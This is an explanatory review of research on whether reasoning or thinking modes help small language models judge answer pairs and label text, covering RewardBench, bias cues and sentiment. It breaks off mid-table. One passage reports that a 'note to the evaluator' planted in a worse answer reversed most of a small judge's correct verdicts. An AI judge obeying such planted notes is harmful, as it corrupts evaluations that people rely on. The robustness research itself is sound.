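# Chain-of-thought and thinking modes in small language models on binary classification and judging

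## What is being compared: small models, reasoning before a verdict, and binary tasks

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Small language models, here those with up to about 14 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card. This makes them attractive for making two-way decisions in bulk, such as whether a message is unsafe, whether a solution is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a review is positive. When a small model assesses text from another model, it acts as a judge.

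A model can give such a verdict immediately (direct answering) or write out some reasoning first. Researchers disagree on whether the reasoning helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of about ten percentage points for small judges, but on other tasks reasoning makes no difference or hurts performance. Some of the disagreement arises because studies use "reasoning" for different set-ups and score them on different scales.

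### Prompted reasoning and thinking modes

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) define a direct answer as one that contains only the answer, such as "1854". A chain of thought also contains other tokens, such as "1856 minus 2 equals 1854". The prompt for a chain typically tells the model to think step by step, and the prompt for a direct answer tells it to answer immediately. The usual explanation of why a chain might help is that it gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token and whatever it writes becomes input for the next step.

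Chain-of-thought prompting came out of work on very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it raised scores only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with an ordinary prompt. That evidence gave little reason to have a small model reason before giving a verdict.

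Since then, some small models have been trained to reason before they answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, with a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The largest models learned to reason from long worked solutions and then from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. The models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned by distillation. They first imitated the outputs of larger teacher models, with thinking on and off, and then wrote their own responses while training moved their token probabilities towards the teacher's. The 2022 result concerned models without this training, so it does not settle how much a small Qwen3 model gains from a chain of thought. A skill learned by solving problems also may not carry over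 to judging, which is the central question of *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Qwen3 is a hybrid model, meaning that the user can switch its thinking off. Normally the response begins with a marker that opens the reasoning passage, and the model writes its reasoning before closing the passage with a second marker. With thinking off, the software writes both markers with nothing between them, and the model continues from there, so the next token belongs to the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 was trained to respond directly after such an empty passage. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) uses a variant that fills the passage in advance with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

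Giving a model an empty thinking passage can differ from turning thinking off with the official setting. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of decisions about images and video, found that the two methods produce identical prompts for the Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, the thinking prompt contains an extra line or flag. These models and the related DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with an empty passage than with the official setting. Most of them are larger than 14 billion parameters, but the same problem can occur at any size.

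Turning thinking mode off also doesn't guarantee an answer without reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, which is above the small range, whether 50 is the correct area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The model's verdict was right under every setting, but the text before it differed.

| Setting | Text before the verdict | Verdict |
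|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | A long passage that calls the width w, derives w² + (2w)² = 125, and so w = 5 and an area of 50 | yes |
| Thinking off | The same derivation, cut to a few short sentences and placed in the answer itself | yes |
| Thinking off, with an instruction to answer without any reasoning | None | yes |

With thinking off, most of the six models in Lei and colleagues' study answered ordinary yes/no questions with only a verdict 80 to 100% of the time. But when the study rewrote numerical exam questions as "is this proposed answer correct?", Qwen3-32B with thinking off still wrote out an explicit inference in 36.9% of its responses. A "non-thinking" score for checking mathematical solutions may therefore combine responses with and without written reasoning.

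### Four binary tasks

In pairwise preference, the standard task for judges, the model is given a question and two answers and picks the better one. Each item has exactly one right choice, so a judge cannot gain by being lenient or strict. But it can favour whichever answer comes first, so careful studies run every pair in both orders.

Checking whether a solution is correct is usually pointwise, meaning that the judge assesses one solution at a time, sometimes with a known good answer (a reference answer) for comparison. In *SLMJury* (2026), a large example, 16 judges each ruled on 64,824 solutions per configuration. Two other models had written the solutions for eight datasets of mathematical, scientific and general questions. Thirteen of the judges were run both with quick verdicts and with reasoning.

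Flagging covers unsafe messages and unsupported text, such as a summary that makes a claim not found in its source. The cases worth catching are often rare, and missing one has very different consequences from raising a false alarm. Text labelling, the oldest of the four tasks, includes deciding whether a review is positive, a remark is ironic, or a document is relevant to a query. This often takes little reasoning, since a reader either sees the answer or does not. People may also disagree about the right label.

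### Reading a verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict is to take the word the model writes. This is easy when the model answers directly. After a chain of thought, software has to find the verdict in the text, and if it fails, the study may count an error the model never made. Sprague and colleagues adapted their extraction to each model and dataset for this reason.

The alternative is a token-probability score, which uses the probabilities of the possible verdict words instead of the word the model produced. Suppose that at the point of the verdict a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.60, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score for "unsafe" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33. The model would most likely answer "safe", but an operator who sets the threshold at 0.2 would flag the message. A score therefore lets the operator choose how cautious to be, which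 a one-word verdict does not. When the model reasons before its verdict, the probability depends on the particular chain of thought it wrote and is often much closer to 0 or 1.

To read the score without a chain, the software has to know where the verdict word will appear. One way to ensure this is to write the start of the answer for the model, but that can lower accuracy. Lei and colleagues began the response with "The answer is" for four models, of which only Qwen3-4B was small, and mean accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 83.85% to 74.66%. This is a reason to be wary of forced formats, although the loss may not carry over in full because they scored the written answer rather than its probability.

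Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed as an improvement on chain-of-thought prompting, samples several chains for each item, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the majority verdict. If each chain has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict on an item, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Voting thus amplifies whatever the model tends to conclude, and it requires the compute of all the chains combined. The vote count also provides a rough score, since four votes out of five for "unsafe" are stronger grounds for suspicion than three.

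### Counting errors

Suppose a small model screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Model flags the message | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 80 / 125, or 64%.
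- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the model catches: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model wrongly flags: 45 / 900, or 5%.

A useless model can have high accuracy. One that flags nothing would be 90% accurate here but catch no unsafe messages. Similarly, when checking solutions, a judge can be accurate by approving everything. One of the two solvers in *SLMJury* gets 95.45% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, right on its own, so a judge that approved all of its solutions without reading them would also be 95.45% accurate.

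How many false alarms a 5% false positive rate produces for each real case depends on how rare the real cases are. With 100 unsafe messages among 100,000, the same model would catch 80 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms. Safety studies therefore often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. In the table above, a limit of 1% allows nine false alarms among the 900 harmless messages. The operator raises the threshold until no more than nine remain. If the model then catches 55 of the 100 unsafe messages, its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 55%. Setting the threshold precisely requires a score with enough distinct values. One model can be more accurate than another and still have lower recall at the same limit.

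### RewardBench and its successors

Much of the evidence on small judges comes from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test reward models, which score answers numerically to guide the training of chatbots. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer known to be better and a "rejected" one. A reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, while a judge usually reads both and picks one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

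The benchmark has four main categories. Chat (358 pairs) compares good replies to everyday requests with weaker ones. Chat Hard (456 pairs) includes answers of similar quality and adversarial pairs, in which the rejected answer can look polished but answer a slightly different request. In most of Safety (740 pairs), the better answer is a refusal and the worse one is harmful, but in 250 pairs the better answer is the helpful one, because a harmless question contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) compares correct programs with buggy ones, and reference solutions in mathematics with wrong ones. People wrote the correct mathematical solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a judge might do well partly by recognising style. Reasoning makes up nearly half of all pairs, so an average over pairs favours methods that help with mathematics and code more than an average over categories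 does.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties, where several answers are equally good. In every domain except ties, which has its own scoring rule, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so chance is 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Zhang and colleagues leave out the ties and present the rest as pairs, so chance is again 50% and their figures are not comparable with those of Malik and colleagues.

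*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) removes style as a clue by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. GPT-4o answered hard questions several times, and the benchmark uses those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the two answers often differ only by a subtle error. Another 270 pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge receives each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

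Tan and colleagues give chance as 50%, which is correct for a judge that guesses once and keeps its guess when the order of the answers changes. A judge that guesses at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picks whichever answer comes first would score zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, scored 40.86%, which is below 50% but well above 25%.

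### Four comparisons

Studies that ask whether reasoning helps a verdict make one of four comparisons, and the results do not mean the same thing.

Sprague and colleagues compare prompted reasoning with a direct prompt on 14 models and 20 datasets. The model stays the same, but the prompts can differ in more than the request to reason. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o (a much larger model) scored 50.86% with a plain prompt and 56.57% with one that made it analyse both answers. The longer prompt also told it to write its own reference answer first, so we can't tell from these two scores alone how much each instruction contributed.

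Comparing a reasoning-trained model with its ordinary counterpart is less controlled. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 79.93% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 67.32%, with the reasoning model using about four times as many tokens. The two models have the same size and architecture but different weights, so some of the gap may come from what the additional training taught the reasoning model, and would remain if it answered without reasoning first.

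Researchers can also fine-tune two copies of a model on the same labels, with reasoning text in the training examples for only one copy. This controls for the starting model and the labels, but it addresses a practical question about how to train a classifier. The reasoning text also often comes from a larger model, which adds knowledge that the labels lack.

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to run one model with thinking on and off, since the weights are identical and the prompt can be too. Jayarao and colleagues do this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the same prompt content in both modes and showing every pair in both orders. The modes still differ in small ways besides thinking, because the study uses the different sampling settings Qwen recommends for each and because Qwen trained each on a different kind of data. Zhang and colleagues use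 the same sampling temperature in both modes for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But their prompt with thinking off still asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so they compare long reasoning with short reasoning and may understate how much reasoning helps a judge compared with giving only a verdict.

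## The case for thinking: small judges on RewardBench

The best evidence that a small judge should reason before its verdict comes from an experiment Jayarao and colleagues published in September 2025. They ran Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench with thinking on and off, and thinking raised mean accuracy by about ten points at every size. They also gave the non-thinking judges several kinds of extra help, but none closed the gap on average. They report that thinking also makes a judge less easily swayed by irrelevant cues.

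### Accuracy by category

The table gives accuracy in percent. The mean counts the four categories equally, and the gains come from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| | gain | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +18.8 | +10.1 |
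| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| | gain | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 | +21.1 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |
| | gain | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 | +10.6 |

The mean gain is nearly the same at every size, but it comes from different categories. The 0.6B model improved a great deal on ordinary chat but hardly at all on Chat Hard and Safety, where it stayed below chance (50%). The 4B model judged 95% of the Chat pairs correctly without thinking, and thinking added one point, or about seven verdicts out of 716. Only Reasoning improved by a similar amount at all three sizes. Averaging over pairs gives Reasoning more weight and raises the gains to 11.7, 13.0 and 13.0 points.

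Thinking also compensated for smaller model size on the pairs that need working out. The 1.7B model with thinking beat the 4B model without it by ten points on Reasoning and matched it on Chat Hard, but was still 12.5 points behind on Safety.

Thinking can make a correct verdict wrong as well as a wrong one correct, so Jayarao and colleagues counted the items that were judged correctly only with thinking or only without it. On Chat Hard, 22.5% of items got a correct verdict only with thinking and 4.0% only without it, a ratio of nearly six to one. The ratio was almost ten to one on Reasoning (16.6% against 1.7%), but only about two to one on Safety and three to two on Chat.

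These counts imply that the 4B model without thinking was right on 81.6% of Reasoning items, but the main results give 77.1%. The two sets of figures agree closely in the other three categories. If 81.6% is correct, the effect of thinking would still be large, but the gain on Reasoning would shrink to about 15 points and the mean gain to a little over nine.

The pattern also appeared in other languages. On a random fifth of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, thinking raised the 4B model's mean accuracy over 23 languages from 75.6% to 84.5%. Reasoning rose by 20.3 points, Chat Hard by 10.9 and Safety by 4.4, while Chat did not change. Mean accuracy rose in every language, by between 4.8 points (simplified Chinese) and 13.1 points (Persian). Chat accuracy, however, fell in 12 of the 23 languages, including a drop from 96.3% to 85.2% in simplified Chinese. The sample is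 too small to conclude much about any single language, but the results give no reason to expect thinking to help on easy conversation.

### Other help for a direct judge

In practice, few people who need better verdicts would choose only between thinking and a bare prompt. They could also show the judge some solved examples or tell it what to look for. Jayarao and colleagues tried four kinds of help with thinking off:

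- three, five or seven examples, each a pair of answers with the correct verdict;
- a rubric, meaning a short list of criteria, with a separate one for each subset of RewardBench;
- a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model;
- several verdicts on each pair, combined into one.

| Qwen3-4B with | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
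| 3 examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| 5 examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| 7 examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Several verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Thinking, no other help | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

The reference answer helped most, raising the mean by 6.2 points, but the judge still scored ten points lower on Reasoning than it did with thinking. Even with a correct program to compare against, the judge has to work out whether a program written in another way does the same thing. Examples and rubrics added almost nothing on Reasoning, presumably because a judge can know what to look for and still miss the bug. Giving the judge seven examples also took more than four times as much computation as thinking.

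Safety is the exception. The 4B model scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7B model scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. For the 4B model, the examples and the reference answer also beat thinking. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation, which seems right, is that whether to refuse a request is a matter of policy, and a judge that does not know the policy cannot deduce it by thinking.

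The size of the rubric's lead is harder to interpret, because the rubrics give away much of the answer. They state that the correct behaviour is to refuse in the subset of dangerous requests and to respond in the subset of harmless questions with alarming words. Most Safety pairs contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a judge with this information has little left to decide. Someone screening live traffic would not know in advance which kind of request to expect and would have to write one rubric for both.

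A general rubric may help much less. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers to Chinese legal questions, tested judges that wrote their own rubric for each question before comparing the answers. Qwen3-14B's score rose only from 77.8% to 78.2%. The researchers suspect that the rubrics covered generic virtues such as clarity and completeness but missed the specific legal issues.

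Rubrics and thinking can also be combined. Jayarao and colleagues gave their aids only to judges with thinking off, so we don't yet know how well a small judge does with both. For Safety, this is the combination most worth trying.

### Resistance to irrelevant cues

A judge should give the same verdict regardless of the order of the answers or what it is told about who wrote them. To test this, Jayarao and colleagues changed such details in 1,000 RewardBench samples and measured how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same.

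| What changed | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Position: the two answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Bandwagon: a line claims that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Identity: a line attributes an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Diversity: a line assigns the author to a social group, such as refugees | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Distraction: a line describes the author's work at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
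| Verbosity: another model pads out the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Mean | 85.3% | 91.1% |

Thinking helped in every row, but the improvement was less uniform within categories. On Chat Hard, the identity line changed the thinking judge's verdict slightly more often than the direct judge's (consistency of 83.7% against 85.7%). Padding changed the most verdicts in both modes, including about one in six with thinking on.

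Consistency is not a separate virtue on top of accuracy, however. When researchers show each pair in both orders, a judge that contradicts itself is right once and wrong once, so every contradiction costs half a pair. On Reasoning, the direct judge contradicted itself on 23.6% of pairs, which cost it 11.8 points of accuracy. The thinking judge did so on 3.6% and lost 1.8 points. Roughly ten of the 19 points that thinking added on Reasoning therefore come from the judge no longer depending on the order. On Chat Hard the same arithmetic assigns only 3.6 of the 18.7 points to steadiness. There, thinking mostly turned verdicts that were wrong in both orders into correct ones. (The consistency figures come from the smaller sample, so the split is approximate.)

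The animal-shelter line also provides a rough baseline for the other cues. It is unrelated to the quality of an answer, yet it changed 10.8% of direct verdicts and 6.2% of thinking ones. Some of these changes probably come from chance in the sampling, and some from the presence of an extra sentence. The bandwagon line exceeded this baseline by only 2.6 percentage points for direct verdicts and 2.0 for thinking ones. The identity line changed fewer direct verdicts than the baseline and barely more thinking ones. So thinking mostly makes the 4B model's verdicts steadier in general, with little sign that it specifically helps the model resist social pressure.

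Pressure can also come from the judge's own instructions, and the evidence on this is mixed. *SLMJury* (June 2026) added one of six personas before the judging prompt: a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor or a helpfulness evaluator. The judge saw one solution at a time with the correct answer and decided whether they matched. The range in the table is the difference in percentage points between a judge's accuracy under its best persona and under its worst.

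| Judge | How it reasons | Range, quick verdicts | Range, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | when prompted | 1.06 | 11.74 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | when prompted | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | when prompted | 10.49 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | thinking mode | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | thinking mode | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Reasoning made three judges more sensitive to the persona and two less so. Most of the changes were small, but accuracy changed a lot for two judges. When Phi-4-mini reasoned as the strict reviewer, its accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 75.7%, and the researchers found that its reasoning had led it to abandon correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when it gave quick verdicts as the lenient teacher. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it started to accept wrong solutions that had a plausible argument. Reasoning cut that loss to 2.4 points but introduced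 a 5.4-point loss under the strict persona.

This is compatible with the claim that thinking makes judges harder to sway, because the two studies apply different kinds of pressure. The personas change the standard of judgement. The strict one tells the judge to lower the score when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to give partial credit, so a judge that shifts its verdicts is partly following instructions. A line about an animal shelter doesn't change the standard, so it gives the judge no reason to shift. The studies also differ in the kind of reasoning, since Phi-4-mini and Llama reasoned because the prompt asked them to, while the Qwen3 judges used a thinking mode built in during training. Qwen3-4B is the only model that both studies tested for robustness, and it became steadier with thinking each time. The claim therefore holds for that model, but an operator should not assume that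 any small judge becomes more robust when the prompt asks for reasoning.

### Weak points in the comparison

All of the judges in the study by Jayarao and colleagues are Qwen3 models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports that Qwen merged the thinking and non-thinking modes in the largest Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and that the small models inherited both modes from them. A model of the same size trained only to answer directly might judge better than Qwen3 with thinking off, but the study doesn't include one.

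The sampling settings may also have put the direct judge at a disadvantage. Following Qwen's recommendations, the researchers sampled direct verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Temperature rescales the token probabilities before the draw, and top-p then discards the least likely tokens once the rest add up to 80%. If the judge gives verdict A a probability of 0.60 and verdict B 0.40, the rescaled probabilities are about 0.64 and 0.36, so it writes B more than a third of the time even though A is more likely. If A has a probability above about 0.73, its rescaled value passes 0.80 and top-p discards B, so chance affects the verdict only in closer cases.

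The accuracy lost to sampling depends on how many pairs are close calls. For a judge whose probabilities match its real accuracy, sampling loses at most about nine points on close calls compared with always taking the likelier verdict. If a third of all pairs were close, the overall loss would be about three points. Voting recovers some of this loss (in the example, a majority of three raises the share of A from 64% to 70%), and the gains from combining verdicts, 0.9 points at 4B and 0.5 at 1.7B, are consistent with a loss of this size. Sampling may therefore account for a few points of the average gap, but it is very unlikely to account for the 19 points on Reasoning. A rerun at temperature zero would be an easy way to settle this.

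Jayarao and colleagues also scored only the judge's written verdict, not its token probabilities, which can contain more information than the verdict when a judge answers directly.

With thinking off, the 4B model probably wrote some explanation along with its verdict. By the study's estimates, generating its output took between 18% and 30% as much computation as reading the prompt, and a bare verdict would have taken far less. If the explanation came before the verdict, the gain from thinking over a one-word verdict could be larger than ten points, but an explanation written after the verdict would have made no difference.

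The 4B model gave its verdict in the required format in more than 99% of cases in both modes, so unreadable answers do not explain the gap.

### A newer model and a harder subject

*How Far Can SLMs Go Without 'Thinking' in the LLM-as-a-Judge Paradigm?*, by Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, is the same work under another title, so its matching result is not independent evidence. The closest thing to an independent replication on a small model from 2026 is Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). That paper is mainly about decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing any text, but it includes Qwen3.5-4B as a control. With thinking off, this judge had to output only a verdict and a probability, so the direct condition is stricter than in the earlier study.

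| Benchmark | Verdict only | Thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 65.6% | 84.0% | +18.4 |
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | 67.3% | 84.7% | +17.4 |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four, 300 items) | 72.3% | 85.0% | +12.7 |

LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which answer actually follows the instruction, and it supplies most of the pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard category. The gain of 17.4 points on LLMBar is close to the 18.7 points that Qwen3-4B gained on Chat Hard. In JudgeBench, the style of the answers gives no clue to which is better. Thinking helped just as much there, so the gain on RewardBench's Reasoning category is unlikely to be an artefact of how its pairs were built.

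In the replication, Subramanian ran the thinking judge with the responses in only one order, while the verdict-only scores average over both, so a preference for one position could have raised or lowered the thinking scores. Thinking was also limited to 4,000 tokens. For between 26% and 63% of verdicts, the judge reached that limit, and the software cut off its reasoning and made it decide. A higher limit might have raised the scores. Neither problem is likely to have produced gains of 13 to 18 points. The larger limitation is that Qwen3.5 comes from the same developer as Qwen3, so the result extends the finding to a newer generation but not to another family.

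Subramanian also tested a much blunter form of persuasion than the cues above, a note to the evaluator added to the worse answer. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts that Qwen3.5-4B gave without thinking. There is no matching figure with thinking on. For anyone judging text from people with a motive to cheat, this gap in the evidence matters more than the effect of an animal-shelter anecdote.

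Legal questions provide much weaker support. Huang and colleagues collected 1,331 pairs of answers, checked by people with legal training, on tasks from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-4B from 73.1% to 74.9% and Qwen3-14B from 77.0% to 77.8%, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 76.6% to 75.7%. Differences of this size could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that thinking usually helps. Scores did rise for four of the five models they tested, which included two large ones, but each gain was less than two points.

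The prompt may be part of the reason. It asks for a short explanation before the verdict, and the researchers describe their other settings as fixed, so the judges probably reasoned a little even with thinking off. But the subject also matters, because thinking can't supply the text of a statute that the model never learned. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a reference answer, its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1% overall, and from 76.6% to 90.7% on questions of legal knowledge.

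This reverses the order that Jayarao and colleagues found, in which thinking helped more than a reference answer. A better reference can also narrow the gap on general questions. Subramanian tested Kev-4B, a decision model built on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, on JudgeBench with reference answers from GPT-5.6. It scored 88.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 84.0% that Qwen3.5-4B reached by thinking. Thinking therefore has the greatest advantage over other help when the judge knows enough to work out the answer and has not been given a good reference answer.

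## The case for answering directly: sentiment, irony and other text labels

Most of the gains on RewardBench came from pairs that a judge has to work through, such as two versions of a program. Supporters of direct answering argue that deciding whether a film review is positive is instead mostly recognition, because the wording indicates a label straight away and there are no intermediate results to calculate and track. Written reasoning therefore adds little, and it may raise minor doubts that lead the model to abandon a correct first reading.

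The case for answering directly makes two claims, that reasoning does not improve labelling and that it makes labelling worse. The evidence for the first claim is good for clear-cut sentiment, but the evidence for the second is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. Results on irony and clinical text do not fit either claim neatly.

### The equals sign

The broadest early evidence comes from a 2024 study by Sprague and colleagues, done before most small models had a thinking mode. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words by a rule), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. In their own tests,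 chain-of-thought also produced large gains on mathematics and almost none on commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

They sorted the questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought. On the others, chain-of-thought barely changed accuracy.

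The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested what the chain contributes by separating planning (turning a problem into equations or a short program) from execution (carrying out the plan). Writing a plan and then answering immediately recovered only part of the gain, and most of it came from writing out the execution. Classifying a film review involves no such execution, so on this account a chain should help little.

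The case for answering directly on sentiment and irony is a prediction, because the experiments covered commonsense, knowledge, mathematical, symbolic and "soft" reasoning but not the labelling of opinions. Chains of thought sometimes help outside mathematics, even though the average gain is small. In the three non-symbolic categories, 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Of those, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics explains most of the effect, but ten models also improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to need several steps.

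### How deliberation could do harm

Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, make the fullest argument that reasoning is harmful. They borrow psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. They argue that people label the sentiment of a sentence quickly, so a model that answers quickly should agree with them more often. They tested large commercial models, so their results are more relevant to this proposed mechanism than to small models.

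The study used 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with a knowledge of finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4o did best when it answered directly. On sentences where all the annotators agreed, a short chain of thought lowered its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) from 89.5 to 84.1, and lowered GPT-4.1's from 89.0 to 77.6. The losses were smaller where the annotators disagreed. This fits the argument, since deliberation can do the most harm when the first reading is obviously right.

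In one failure case, annotators usually labeled a 1% rise in sales positive. With longer chains of thought, models sometimes reasoned that such a small rise means little, especially if it came from buying another business, and labeled it neutral or even negative. Vamvourellis and Mehta call this reasoning economically sound, but the answers were marked wrong because the annotators applied a different standard.

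Results from another prompt in the same study weaken the case for answering directly. This prompt asked for the label first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not change the label, yet GPT-4.1's macro-F1 on the unanimous sentences still fell from 89.0 to 83.0. About half of the 11.4-point loss with a short chain therefore probably comes from the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, losing 3.0 points with the label-first prompt and 5.4 with a short chain.

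Nearly all of the added errors involve the neutral label, which matters for two-way decisions. With a short chain, GPT-4.1 called neutral sentences positive in 21.1% of all cases, up from 14.4%. It confused positive with negative in only 1.3% of cases, up from 0.4%, while GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of cases with or without the chain. How much reasoning hurts a binary classifier therefore depends on the question. If the question is "positive or negative?" and the text is clearly one or the other, reasoning does almost no harm. If the question is "positive or not?", neutral sentences count as "not", and accuracy calculated from GPT-4.1's verdicts falls from 81.3% to 75.6%.

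### Binary sentiment in small models

*Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tests reasoning in models, including small ones, on three datasets with increasing numbers of labels: IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), Amazon product reviews (five grades) and GoEmotions (27 emotions in social media comments). Huang and Wang ran twelve pairs of models or modes, one with reasoning and one without, on all three datasets with 0 to 50 solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 504 configurations. They conclude that reasoning lowers F1 by up to 19.9 points on binary sentiment and raises it by up to 16.0 points on the 27 emotions.

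The 19.9-point loss is weak evidence about small models, and even about reasoning. It comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built from. With no examples in the prompt, R1 scored 78.0 and V3 scored 97.9. Both scored 99.3 at their best number of examples. R1 can therefore still recognise a favourable review, and its low score more likely reflects how it handled the prompt without examples.

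The small reasoning-trained models lost less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 5.3 points below Llama-3.1-8B without examples and 2.1 points below it at the best number of examples. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, the gap was about 1.5 points in both cases. These losses may come from the additional training and not from the reasoning itself.

Switching thinking on and off within one model avoids that problem. The table gives zero-shot F1 scores for the five small models that Huang and Wang tested this way.

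| Model | Film reviews (2 labels), off → on | Product reviews (5 labels), off → on | Emotions (27 labels), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3-2B | 95.3 → 95.4 | 74.1 → 63.9 | 32.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 → 97.5 | 75.9 → 69.9 | 37.5 → 38.7 |
| Granite 3.3-8B | 96.6 → 95.7 | 79.8 → 77.3 | 28.9 → 31.6 |
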